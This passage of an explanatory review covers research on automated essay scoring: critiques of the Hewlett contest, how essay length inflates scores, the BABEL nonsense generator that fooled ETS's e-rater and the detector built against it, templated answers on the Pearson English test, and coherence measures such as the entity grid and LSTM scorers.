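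He also objected that nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures produce 405 figures, some of which will look impressive by chance. Since each test set had only 304 to 601 pieces of writing, this is a good reason to distrust the best result on any set, but a much weaker reason to distrust the medians.

### The replies

Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that the criticisms mostly did not add up and that his critics were doing little research of their own. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis. He said major vendors had let him test their software only on the condition that he not run one, but that others could take the work further. Perelman (2017), in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, adds that the agreement with the vendors ruled out any statistical test comparing their scores with the raters', a serious restriction for a study whose main result was that comparison.

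The team later released the test scores of seven of the nine vendors. According to Perelman, a 2016 analysis by Bennett and Zhang found that the human raters were more reliable. Shermis's 2014 journal article endorsed automated scoring with qualifications and ended with a fairly long list of limitations.

The stronger claim had already spread to an Australian report on machine scoring for NAPLAN, the country's national school tests, which stated that every engine in the trial had agreed with the raters better than the raters agreed with each other. This is false, because Lexile did worse than the raters on every set but one. By March 2013, Smarter Balanced had reduced its plans for machine scoring and intended to have people score 40% of the writing section. One of its directors said the technology had not advanced as fast as the group expected.

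### Short answers counted as essays

Sets 3 to 7 consist of short answers, with averages between 99 and 173 words, while sets 1, 2 and 8 each average more than 360. Raters scored sets 3 to 6 for understanding a text rather than for writing, and sets 5 and 6 are described as reading tests in their materials.

The scoring notes for set 6 list the obstacles a student might mention, including flammable gases, violent winds and laws against low-flying airships. Perelman thought he could score these answers well by counting keywords and their synonyms. Counting keywords might be a reasonable way to score a reading question, but scoring such answers well is poor evidence that an engine can judge writing.

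Morgan replied that the team had spent three months asking every state for long essays. He admitted that some pieces were shorter than the team had wanted, but said the states classed them as essays. His reply explains why short answers were included, but the results on them still aren't evidence about longer writing.

The organisers also removed all paragraph breaks. Perelman criticises the study for this, since paragraphs help show how an essay is organised. Removing them may have made the engines look worse than they were, because some engines use paragraph breaks in scoring.

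### Why longer timed essays tend to be better

Perelman's wider complaint is that scoring engines reward length. He titled his 2014 reply to Shermis *When "The State of the Art" Is Counting Words*, and in the NAPLAN report he describes length as the strongest single proxy for most engines.

In a timed test, length is some evidence of quality. The rubric for set 1 gives a 3 to a letter whose reasons have "minimal elaboration" and a 6 to one with fully elaborated reasons and specific details. Elaboration takes words, and a student who has plenty to say and writes fluently will write more before time runs out.

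Li and Ng reprint a letter from set 1 that deserves a 3. It argues that computers help people, entertain them and let them keep in touch, but it barely develops these reasons and uses "so as you can see" three times. Explaining how video calls help a family in two countries would make it better and longer, but repeating the phrase would also add length without improving the letter.

The link between length and score weakens as writers get more time. An earlier chapter by Perelman combines data from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and essays from MIT. He gives the share of the variation in scores that length explains, and the correlations below are the square roots of those shares.

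| Writing conditions | Share of score variance that length accounts for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | About 20% | About 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed psychology essays of up to 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

Besides the time allowed, these essays differ in their students and tasks, and a word limit makes most essays similar in length. Students also knew more about some subjects than others, and Perelman notes that length matters less when they know the subject. Still, the pattern is steep enough that a test designer could probably weaken the link between length and score by allowing more time and setting a word limit.

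### How much agreement comes from length

At the top of the range for 25-minute essays, a program that only counted words would correlate with the scores at 0.77. On the ASAP essays, the median engine's correlations with the final scores ran from 0.67 to 0.81, though the figures are not directly comparable because the essays differ. Attali and Burstein had already warned that length alone can come close to the level of agreement between human raters. According to Perelman, ETS researchers later found that word count could replace two of e-rater's features, organisation and development.

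This doesn't mean that an engine has only counted words. One way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely engine and rater agree once the part of each score that length predicts is gone:

partial correlation = (r_ER − r_EL × r_RL) / √((1 − r_EL²)(1 − r_RL²))

Here E is the engine's score, R the rater's and L the length. Suppose the engine correlates with the rater at 0.80 and with length at 0.85, and the rater correlates with length at 0.70. The result is

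(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.7225)(1 − 0.49)) ≈ 0.54

The invented engine's scores reflect something besides length, but they also follow length more closely than the rater's scores do. This is a concern because padding an essay could change the engine's score more than the rater's.

### Trying to remove length

In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (2021), Jeon and Strube tried to reduce the influence of length on automated scores. They first showed that a very simple neural scorer could match the best published results on ASAP, which suggests that the link between length and score in these data makes high agreement easier to reach. They then built a scorer that compares an essay's content with that of essays at different score levels, and it performed about as well as the best systems. High agreement therefore does not require an engine to use length directly,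 but content can still reflect length indirectly, because an essay that makes more points usually has more words.

A cruder method is to subtract from each essay's score the score predicted from its length, and it shows what can go wrong. Suppose 300-word essays average a 3, and the average rises by one point with each additional 100 words.

| Essay | Words | Rater's score | Score predicted from length | Difference |
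|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reason, briefly explained | 150 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Three reasons, each with an example | 450 | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

The two essays tie once the effect of length is subtracted. The subtraction removes the reward for padding, but it also removes the credit for two more reasons and their examples, because these also correlate with length in these data. If length correlates with quality at 0.70, subtracting everything length predicts removes 49% of the variance in quality.

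Statistics on ordinary essays cannot separate the effect of padding from the effect of useful additional writing, because the scores don't show why an essay is long. Developers can test for padding's effect by lengthening some essays without improving them and checking whether their scores rise. An engine whose scores don't rise in this test can still give credit for longer essays when the extra words improve the essay.

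### The data after the contest

The contest essays, known as ASAP, became the most widely used data for research on automated scoring. Researchers later added trait scores to make a version called ASAP++. In 2024, Li and Ng found that ASAP was still the main collection for testing new engines. They think this is unusual for such a popular task and attribute it to the difficulty of collecting essays and the cost of expert scoring.

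A successor dataset, often called ASAP 2.0, came with another Kaggle contest in 2024. It has 24,000 argumentative essays scored from 1 to 6, of which 17,307 are for training. The training essays run from 150 to 1,656 words, so they include none of the very short answers found in the 2012 data. The top five teams on the public leaderboard reached QWKs of 0.827 to 0.833 (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026, *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*).

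Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of engine on 13,845 of the essays and tested them on 1,731 others.

| Engine | QWK, researchers' test essays | QWK, Kaggle's test essays |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a neural language model | 0.760 | 0.767 |
| DeBERTaV3, a newer model of the same type | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Several neural models combined | 0.815 | 0.807 |
| Three programs voting, using hand-picked features | 0.822 | 0.840 |

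The winning features include word and sentence counts, word length and spelling errors, much like Page's list from the 1960s, as well as which words an essay contains. Modern programs can combine such features far more flexibly than Page's equation could. BERT and DeBERTaV3 were at a disadvantage because they received only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each essay. That may not explain the whole gap, since models designed for longer texts did no better.

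Teams reach a high QWK partly by tuning for the measure itself. The team in second place on the leaderboard adjusted the cut-offs between score levels before combining five neural scorers by a vote. Ordinary rounding turns a prediction of 5.4 into a 5, but a team can lower the cut-off for a 6 if this raises QWK on essays whose scores it knows. The scorer still ranks the essays in the same order, so it is no better at identifying the stronger essay.

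The scores are also very unevenly distributed. Only 156 of the 17,307 training essays got a 6, so a random test set of 1,731 would contain about 16 such essays. An engine could misjudge most of these and lose little QWK.

Li and Ng object that researchers who build new engines typically report a higher average QWK without finding out where the improvement came from. The engine may have got better at scoring persuasive essays but not stories, or at telling good organisation from bad, or only at assigning the rarer scores. Li and Ng want researchers to examine the errors as well as the averages.

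A high score on the original ASAP also doesn't show how well an engine would score other kinds of essays. Its writers were US students in grades 7 to 10, most of them probably native English speakers, working under time limits. Li and Ng recommend testing every engine on at least one other collection, such as essays by English learners or homework with a set length, where word count may be much less useful.

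Some researchers train on seven of the ASAP tasks and test on the eighth, to see whether an engine can handle a new one. Li and Ng doubt that this set-up makes sense, because the engine can end up training on stories and answers to reading questions, scored under different rubrics, and then scoring an argument. They add that most neural scorers trained and tested on the same task receive only essays and scores, not the writing task or the rubric. This matters little in ASAP, since students were generally trying to answer the task.

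## The BABEL generator: nonsense essays that scored well

Most of the people who fooled e-rater in 2001 were writing experts, and they had a description of the engine. Perelman says in *BABEL Generator* that defenders of automated scoring often replied that experts might trick an engine but students could not. Perelman, who had criticised the Hewlett trial, decided to test this claim with a computer program that had no understanding of what it wrote.

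In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given one to three keywords, it returns about 500 words of fluent nonsense. Perelman recalls in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the team met once a week and finished in four weeks. They worked largely from Attali and Burstein's published account of e-rater's features.

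### How BABEL writes

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, trace BABEL to the Dada Engine, a program that produces random text from a grammar, which is a set of sentence frames with slots and lists of words that can fill each slot. BABEL's essays reuse these frames, so snow "lies in the realm of literature" in one essay and money "lies in the realm of philosophy" in another.

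An invented frame of this kind might be:

[keyword] lies in the [area] of [subject] as well as the [area] of [subject].

This frame uses three words for "area" (realm, field, study) and five subjects. No subject appears twice in a sentence, so the frame yields 3 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 180 sentences for a single keyword. All of them are grammatical because the frame is, but none contains any information about the keyword.

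One BABEL essay contains the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The spelling is correct, the word order is normal, and the main words are long and rare. The next sentence begins "The reply to this query is", which links it to the question, so the passage has some cohesion but no coherence. The essays also have paragraphs, transition phrases, and a little of the task's vocabulary, which comes from the keywords, but they have no argument or evidence.

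The BABEL essays also contain grammatical errors. Perelman points to missing articles and wrong prepositions, and one essay contains the word "enlightenmented". E-rater often misses such errors. Perelman cites studies in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, found only about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors.

### What the engines gave it

ETS sold practice GRE tests on a website called Score It Now, where e-rater scored the essays. Perelman's team submitted BABEL essays for 20 of these tests, each with an issue task and an argument task. They accidentally left out one argument essay, and e-rater did not score one issue essay because, at 1,071 words, it was too long. That left 38 scores, 19 for each task.

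Sixteen essays got a 6, the top score, eighteen got a 5, and four got a 4. The averages were 5.4 on issue tasks and 5.3 on argument tasks, although the two tasks ask for quite different kinds of writing.

BABEL's usual length was about 500 words because some other engines accepted no more than that. For e-rater, Perelman made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. His list of scores and word counts gives this pattern:

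| Words | Essays | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621–896 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 910–946 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Unlike longer student essays, longer BABEL essays contain no extra ideas, yet they clearly scored higher than shorter ones. This makes Perelman's results close to a controlled test of padding, though he did not set out to run one.

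The service also returned comments with the scores. Some of the top-scoring essays earned praise for a "clear and insightful position", which is the wording of the GRE criteria for a 6.

The evidence on other engines is thinner. Perelman reports high scores from the three others his team could access: LightSide, EASE (built for the online course provider edX) and My Access, a classroom version of the commercial engine IntelliMetric. *Computerized Grading* (Cody, 2014) describes a BABEL essay on Canada's Fair Elections Act that scored 5.4 out of 6, which put it in the 90th percentile. NEPC's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays* reports the same score for an essay on privacy, which BABEL called "privateness".

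The team could not test BABEL on the Intelligent Essay Assessor because Peter Foltz of Pearson had refused Perelman access in 2012, saying Perelman wanted to show why it didn't work. The engine flags essays that are unlike any of the scored ones, so it might have caught BABEL, but nobody outside Pearson could check.

Journalists later got mixed results from e-rater. Perelman demonstrated BABEL for a 2018 KQED radio story, *More States Opting to Robo-Grade Student Essays by Computer*, and the essay got a 6. In 2019 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, submitted two BABEL essays to the practice service, and each got a 4, which was also the usual score for Perelman's shortest essays.

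### The ETS detector

ETS responded by building an advisory for BABEL essays. Cahill and Flor worked at ETS, and Chodorow had helped to run the 2001 test.

They first generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 writing tasks, choosing the keywords for each task by hand. The five types of task came from a graduate admissions test, a test for people entering teacher training and a test of English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or 5, and its existing advisories flagged none of them.

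A 2016 version added features for coherence, grammaticality and the use of sources. It gave more 3s on three of the five task types. On the task that asks test-takers to compare two sources, the scores did not change, and Perelman describes them as almost entirely 5s.

The researchers then collected student essays on the same tasks, leaving out any that human raters had scored 0. They chose these good-faith essays to have a similar spread of e-rater scores to the BABEL essays. Otherwise the detector might simply have learned that BABEL essays tend to score well.

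The detector is a random forest, a program made up of many decision trees. Each tree classifies an essay by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its e-rater features, such as whether its average word length is above some value. The detector then uses the classification that most trees reach. The researchers trained it on 165,070 essays and tested it on another 41,260. It correctly identified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 good-faith essays.

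Next they ran it on 434,656 more essays from real tests, where any flag would presumably be a false alarm. It flagged 90 across all five types of task, or about one essay in 4,800. Their summary reports only 76, which is the count for the fifth type alone. Human raters had found 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 a score of 1, and given the remaining essay a 2. Sending these essays to a second rater would cost little and harm nobody.

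One of the flagged essays calls the reading section of the test the "perusing" section and refers to "characteristic predators", apparently meaning natural predators. Someone seems to have taken an ordinary answer and swapped in synonyms, which is a crude version of what BABEL does.

Cahill and colleagues also explain why detection was so easy. They compared the features of BABEL essays and student essays using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. The statistic for vocabulary rarity was 1.00 on all five types of task, so a single cut-off on that feature would have separated nearly all the BABEL essays from the student essays.

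So e-rater already measured the word rarity that distinguished BABEL's essays from students', but its linear scoring equation added credit for rarer words even when they were rarer than any student's. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, concluded that human GRE raters appeared to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater can give a nonsensical essay a 1, however good its vocabulary.

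A detector that relies on BABEL's odd vocabulary would probably miss nonsense written in plain words, so the researchers tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged 0.092 to 0.096, depending on the type of task, and student essays 0.103 to 0.135. The two groups barely overlapped on four types of task but overlapped much more on the comparison of sources, where e-rater had given BABEL essays their highest scores.

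### The dispute over the detector

Perelman replied that the advisory "solves a problem that does not exist". No student can run BABEL in an exam room, and he had built it to expose a weakness in the engines. In his view, catching BABEL essays mainly helped ETS's public relations. The advisory would still miss students who padded their essays and memorised long words.

Cahill and colleagues also thought that students were unlikely to write anything so incoherent in a test. But the advisory is still useful on practice websites, where a student can paste in any text, and Cahill and colleagues suggested giving flagged essays a 0 there.

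Perelman is also right that a flag doesn't change the scoring equation. If an engine gives nonsense a 5 and a separate program then rejects the essay, the engine itself still can't detect the nonsense. The ETS researchers partly agreed, writing that better measures of qualities such as cohesion were perhaps more important than catching each new trick.

But Perelman went further and called for ETS to immediately stop using e-rater on its tests for teachers and English learners. BABEL alone does not justify that, because these tests also had human raters. According to a 2020 ETS web page he quotes, the GRE averages the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree. That gives e-rater a bigger role than the check ETS described in 2014, but an essay that got a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from a human rater would still go to a second human rater.

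It is also unclear how much of BABEL's success a student could copy. The GRE allows 30 minutes for each essay, so a student would have to type about 32 words a minute without pausing to reach 950 words. She would also have to spell correctly and remember hundreds of rare words.

In the KQED story, Nitin Madnani of ETS made a broader defence, saying that a student who pays attention to everything the engine measures and puts it all into an essay is no longer gaming but writing well. Page had said much the same about PEG. BABEL is a counterexample, because its essays contain nearly everything e-rater measured and are terribly written. Madnani's argument can hold only for people, and only if they cannot learn to produce all these features without also learning to write.

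Perelman made the more general argument behind the dispute in an interview with the Canadian Broadcasting Company, which Cody quotes. He described writing as "the transfer of thoughts from one mind to another mind" and said that an engine that rewards complete nonsense cannot be grading that. In his 2020 article, he compares proxies to a large library in a house, whose owner has probably read a lot, though anyone can buy books by the foot to look well read.

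The comparison is good, but it also shows where he overstates his case. A library is decent evidence about people who buy books to read them. Similarly, e-rater ranked students in much the same order as human raters did when the essays were ordinary. Correct spelling and a wide vocabulary help a writer communicate, so a score based on them has some relation to communication. But BABEL proves that e-rater could give its top score to an essay that communicated nothing.

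Paul Deane, whose argument Perelman discusses, defended e-rater along similar lines. He held that fluent, accurate writers have more attention left for argument and audience, so fluency is worth measuring. Perelman objects that much of the supporting research used 12- or 15-minute exercises by schoolchildren, and that later studies of the mental effort of writing mostly concerned spelling and handwriting. Both provide limited evidence about adults writing at a keyboard. Even if Deane is right, a test still has to measure whether writers used the extra attention for argument and audience.

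### Simulated gaming

A student is more likely to add a few impressive words to a real essay than to write pure nonsense. ETS researchers tested the effect of such words in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014). According to Cahill and colleagues, a program replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and the e-rater score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays.

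Perelman fairly objected that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. ETS calls its vocabulary feature NWF_MEDIAN, and if it is a median, as its name suggests, changing ten words out of 200 can move it only slightly. BABEL changes nearly all the content words. Neither study shows what would happen if a coached student changed, say, a fifth of the words.

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, offered a way to turn such questions into numbers. ETS later patented a method of this kind, which Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describe. The engine scores a set of real answers. A program then alters every answer in the way a student might, and the engine scores them again. In its simplest form, the measure is

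susceptibility = average score after the change − average score before it

Suppose two engines agree equally well with raters and both give a set of answers an average score of 2.0. After a program adds ten academic-sounding words to each answer, one engine's average rises to 2.1 and the other's to 2.8. Susceptibility to this trick is the rise in average score, so it is 0.1 for the first engine and 0.8 for the second. Quadratic weighted kappa on ordinary answers would not show this difference.

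Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source engines that had done well in a later Hewlett contest for short answers. They made answers longer, reused words from the question and added general academic words. Some of these changes had large effects, and the engines differed greatly in how susceptible they were. They also found that nobody could predict an engine's susceptibility from its design alone, so its builder has to test for it.

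### What test-takers have been caught doing

Students were writing to a formula well before software scored their tests. Perelman cites a 1983 report on placement essays at Brooklyn College, where human readers noticed at once that a whole batch used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

ETS calls language of this sort shell. Madnani, Heilman and colleagues (2012) define it in *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse* as the words that organise claims and evidence, rather than the claims and evidence themselves. Examples include "The argument states that" and a longer phrase from a real GRE essay, "there are some logical mistakes in it". Honest writers need some shell, so its presence does not prove gaming. It becomes a problem when a student memorises a lot of it and has few claims or little evidence to go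 with it.

Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, ran a shell detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays and had some of them rescored. They found no evidence that shell had affected the scores test-takers received. This is reassuring about the GRE but is weak evidence about e-rater alone, because GRE scores depend heavily on human raters.

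The raters in Ramineni and Williamson's study reported that shell text was common in essays from China. The researchers explain, in a passage reprinted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, that ETS trains raters to be neutral about shell text and look for original ideas beyond it. They add that e-rater has no such training and "may be overscoring essays with the heavy presence of shell text".

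That fits the explanation ETS researchers had already suggested for e-rater's high scores in mainland China. Perelman suggests another cause, that e-rater misses more than half of the article errors Mandarin speakers make. But that would not explain why Taiwan showed no such gap. He also thinks e-rater marks down African American candidates because it is good at spotting non-standard verb forms. That is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

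Some schoolchildren have used much cruder tricks. Utah lets an engine score most of its state test essays alone and sends about 20% to a person. Cyndee Carter, an official there, told KQED that one student had filled a page with the letter "b" and got a good score. Others wrote one good paragraph and copied it four times, the trick that had worked best against e-rater in 2001. Some padded their essays with long quotations from the source text or the question. Carter said the state had the program changed after each discovery. She was speaking from memory and gave no count of how many pupils tried these tricks and failed.

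In September 2020 The Verge reported an even simpler method. A 12-year-old taking courses on Edgenuity, an online learning platform, got full marks by answering questions with two sentences followed by a string of loosely related keywords. These were short-answer questions, and a program that checks for keywords is much cruder than e-rater. Still, the boy's mother, a history professor, needed no inside knowledge to work out how the program graded. She watched him and read the correct answers that Edgenuity displayed.

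Other tactics work on human raters too. Orion Taraban, who runs a GRE tutoring company, told KQED that he teaches students to invent studies, with a professor, a university and convincing results. Madnani said that ETS sees a lot of this, and that a human rater with perhaps two minutes for an essay would not check the facts either.

The best-documented gaming by real test-takers is on the Pearson Test of English. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, say that memorised responses are by far the most common gaming strategy on the test. Candidates learn templates from websites by heart. One template begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and leaves gaps for the topic.

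This kind of template works like one of BABEL's frames, except that a person has to memorise it. It also weakens Madnani's defence, because a candidate can supply advanced vocabulary and correct sentences that someone else wrote.

In 2022 Pearson began to detect heavily templated answers automatically and give them a 0. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) explain how the detector for essays works in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. It compares short runs of words in an answer with known templates and with the writing task, allowing for small changes, and counts the words that match neither. Suppose the task is about tourism and a candidate has memorised "There is no denying that ___ has both champions and critics". Ten of the eleven words in the finished sentence come from the template and "tourism" comes from the task, so the detector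 counts none of them as the candidate's own.

The researchers trained the detector on 213 answers and tested it on 106. Human experts had marked 55 of the test answers as heavily templated. The detector flagged 32 of these and none of the other 51. Pearson had set it to limit false alarms, which could seriously harm honest candidates. In 2024 the company announced an added check by human raters.

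People find templates hard to recognise as well. When Pearson had 4,000 answers labelled twice, the two labels agreed on 77% of them. Raters tend to mistake a template for the candidate's own work until they have seen it more than once.

Neither paper compares scores with and without a template, so they don't show how many points one is worth. Candidates do respond to the engine, however. After Pearson released its first detector, the share of answers it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that candidates had changed templates rather than given them up, and recent answers and social media posts confirmed this. Influencers were telling their followers that the algorithm had changed. Each new version of the detector caught a larger share of answers at first, then a smaller one as new templates spread. Some of the online advice has since improved, and videos now warn candidates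 that a template alone will not earn a high score and that they must write about the topic and avoid mistakes in the parts they add.

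## Cohesion and the test of shuffled sentences

One way to test a scoring engine is to change only the order of the sentences in a good essay. This is simpler than the BABEL test, which strings together new sentences that make no sense. Tim McGee reversed the order of an essay's sentences, and it kept its score on the Intelligent Essay Assessor, whose measure of content ignores order. To detect the change, an engine has to measure how one sentence leads to the next.

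### Abrupt changes of topic

The first version of e-rater did not directly measure whether each sentence followed from the last. Miltsakaki and Kukich (2000), in *The Role of Centering Theory's Rough-Shift*, tested such a measure based on centering theory, a linguistic account of how a reader's attention moves through a text.

The theory ranks the people and things in each sentence, with the subject first, then the indirect object, the object and everything else. A sentence's link to the previous one is the highest-ranked person or thing from the previous sentence that it mentions again. In "Maria bought a bicycle. She rode it to the library. A new law gives the library more money," Maria links the second sentence to the first and is also the subject of the second. The library links the third sentence to the second, but the subject of the third is a new law. This is a rough shift because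 the link has changed and the new link is not the highest-ranked thing in its sentence.

Miltsakaki and Kukich looked for rough shifts in 100 GMAT essays. They didn't trust software to identify which expressions referred to the same thing, so they marked these by hand. A program then classified the transitions within each paragraph. On average, rough shifts made up 23% of the transitions in essays that raters had scored 6, 25% in those scored 5, 43% in those scored 4, and about 55% in those scored 3, 2 or 1. The measure therefore separated good essays from weaker ones but didn't distinguish among the three lowest scores.

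Adding the percentage of rough shifts to e-rater's score improved the fit to the raters' scores, and a difference of 40 percentage points changed the predicted score by about half a point. When the researchers predicted each essay's score from the other essays, the new measure brought 57% of the predictions closer to the rater's score, a modest gain. Some predictions got much worse. One essay with a score of 1 had no rough shifts, and its predicted score rose from 1.4 to 2.5.

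In 195 of the 211 rough shifts, the new sentence's most prominent item was a noun phrase, so unclear pronouns were rarely the problem. The noun phrase usually introduced another topic that the student then dropped.

Personal stories got low scores because the tasks didn't call for them, but a story with "I" as the subject of every sentence counted as highly coherent. The researchers therefore made the measure ignore "I". This helped it predict scores, even though a story that doesn't answer the task can still be coherent.

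The measure also misses other kinds of order. When the researchers showed a few essays to ETS writing experts, one judged an essay coherent because its examples were in chronological order, although the measure had marked it down.

### Counting links between sentences

Coh-Metrix, a program for analysing texts, directly counts cohesive links, including connectives such as "because", references back to earlier sentences, and words that neighbouring sentences share. One might expect essays with more of these links to seem more coherent.

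Crossley and McNamara (2010), in *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency*, found mostly the opposite. Two experienced raters scored 184 untimed essays by college students, giving an overall score and separate scores for 14 features. Rated coherence, which included how easy the essay was to understand, correlated with the overall score at 0.80, more than any other feature. But in the 123 essays that the researchers used to look for patterns, most of the Coh-Metrix counts that were clearly related to rated coherence fell as it rose.

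| What Coh-Metrix counted | Correlation with rated coherence |
|---|---|
| References back to earlier sentences | −0.35 |
| Causal verbs and particles | −0.26 |
| Connectives of time | −0.24 |
| Conjunctions of cause | −0.21 |
| Content words shared between sentences | −0.19 |
| Subordinating conjunctions such as "until" and "though" | +0.24 |

Crossley and McNamara think the exception reflects complex sentences, which raters tend to reward, rather than cohesion.

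They attribute the negative correlations to how much raters know about the usual topics. A reader who sees "The bridge was closed. Sam was late" supplies the missing "so" without effort, and earlier research on reading suggests that knowledgeable readers can benefit from such gaps. Alternatively, weaker writers may repeat themselves and lean on stock connectives, in which case cohesive links would accompany poor writing without causing the low scores. The two raters' coherence scores correlated at only 0.37 before a third rater settled large differences, and the high correlation between coherence and overall scores could partly be a halo effect.

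A later experiment supports the duller explanation. Crossley and McNamara (2016), in *Say more and be more coherent*, had 35 students write two essays each and then spend 15 minutes adding to each one. An expert made a more cohesive copy of both the original and expanded versions by repeating key words across sentences and paragraphs and replacing vague references, such as changing "This is important" to "Showering is important". Twelve raters who didn't know the purpose of the study scored the resulting 280 essays from 1 to 6.

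| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.47 |
| Original with added cohesion | 2.81 |
| With the student's additions | 2.91 |
| With both | 3.02 |

So raters do reward cohesion when someone who knows what the essay needs adds it. The location of the links also seems to matter. Word overlap between paragraphs correlated with the scores at 0.49, while overlap between sentences correlated at only 0.12, which wasn't statistically significant. Some of the higher correlation for paragraphs may come from length, because the students' additions also raised paragraph overlap.

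These results are a problem for scoring equations that use such counts. An equation fitted to the 2010 essays might give "because" a negative weight, and a student who added one where the argument needed it would lose points. With a positive weight, a student could gain points by scattering "because" through an essay that explains nothing. Under either weight, a connective that helps the reader counts the same as one that doesn't. Shuffling the sentences also leaves the number of connectives unchanged.

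### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, used a representation that does change when sentences are shuffled. Their entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, meaning a person or thing in the text. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of that sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. If an entity has two roles in one sentence, the cell records the higher-ranked role.

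Here is an invented paragraph of four sentences:

1. Maria bought a bicycle.
2. She rode the bicycle to school.
3. The school had one rack.
4. Scooters filled the rack.

| Sentence | Maria | Bicycle | School | Rack | Scooters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – | – |
| 2 | S | O | X | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | S | O | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | O | S |

Shuffled into the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the paragraph reads: "The school had one rack. Maria bought a bicycle. Scooters filled the rack. She rode the bicycle to school."

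| Sentence | Maria | Bicycle | School | Rack | Scooters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | – | S | O | – |
| 1 | S | O | – | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | O | S |
| 2 | S | O | X | – | – |

The rows are the same, but the columns now have gaps. The program turns a grid into features by reading down each column and recording every step from one sentence to the next. Five columns with three steps each give 15 steps.

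| The entity appears in | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 4 | 0 |
| Only the first | 3 | 6 |
| Only the second | 3 | 7 |
| Neither | 5 | 2 |

The real features are more detailed because they distinguish between S, O and X and can follow an entity through three sentences. Each feature's value is the share of all steps that match a particular pattern. For instance, "subject, then subject again" occurs once among the original's 15 steps, so its value is 1/15. A learning procedure then looks for feature weights that give each original text a higher total than its shuffled versions.

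Barzilay and Lapata trained and tested the method on news reports about earthquakes and official reports of aviation accidents, with up to 20 shuffled versions of each text. It ranked the original above a shuffled version in 87% of the earthquake pairs and 90% of the accident pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler version, which treated only identical nouns as the same entity and ignored grammatical roles, scored 81% and 86%.

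Those figures slightly overstate the full method's performance. Software for working out what a pronoun refers to does badly on shuffled text, so the researchers ran it on the originals and carried the answers over. In the example, the grid still treats "she" as Maria in the shuffled paragraph, where a reader might be unsure. A scoring engine couldn't do the same with a disordered essay, because it would have no well-ordered original to work from.

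The grid also learned patterns specific to each kind of text. Its accuracy was 67% when it was trained on earthquake reports and tested on accident reports, and 70% the other way round. An engine that scores both stories and arguments would probably need training on both.

Some kinds of disorder barely affect the grid. If the four sentences are reversed, each keeps the same neighbours, so there are still four cases of an entity appearing in two adjacent sentences. Only the grammatical roles could reveal the reversal. A student could also fill a column by naming the same thing in every sentence, even if the sentences make no sense together.

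### How a neural scorer works

A neural scorer starts with a vector for every word, as latent semantic analysis does, and uses no grids or counts. Usually another program has already learned these vectors from a large body of text.

Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng's 2016 neural scorer processes the essay one word at a time with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The network keeps a list of numbers as a running state and updates it at each word by combining it with the word's vector. Learned "gates" control how much of the old state carries over. After the last word, the scorer averages the states from every position to get one vector for the whole essay.

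A final step turns that vector into a score. In a simplified example with only two numbers, the essay vector is (0.6, 0.2) and the learned weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so the weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts this to 0.69, which on a scale of 2 to 12 becomes 2 + 0.69 × 10, or about 8.9.

The weights start out random, so the first scores are random too. Training compares each score with the rater's and slightly adjusts all the numbers in the network, including the word vectors, to reduce the error. Nobody programs the network to measure grammar or organisation.

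Unlike latent semantic analysis, this network can respond to word order, because each state depends on the words before it. But shuffling whole sentences leaves the order within each sentence intact, and averaging the states may blur the remaining differences between the original and shuffled essays. The network is also unlikely to learn much about sentence order from the training essays if nearly all the well-written ones have their sentences in a sensible order.

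### Shuffling the contest essays

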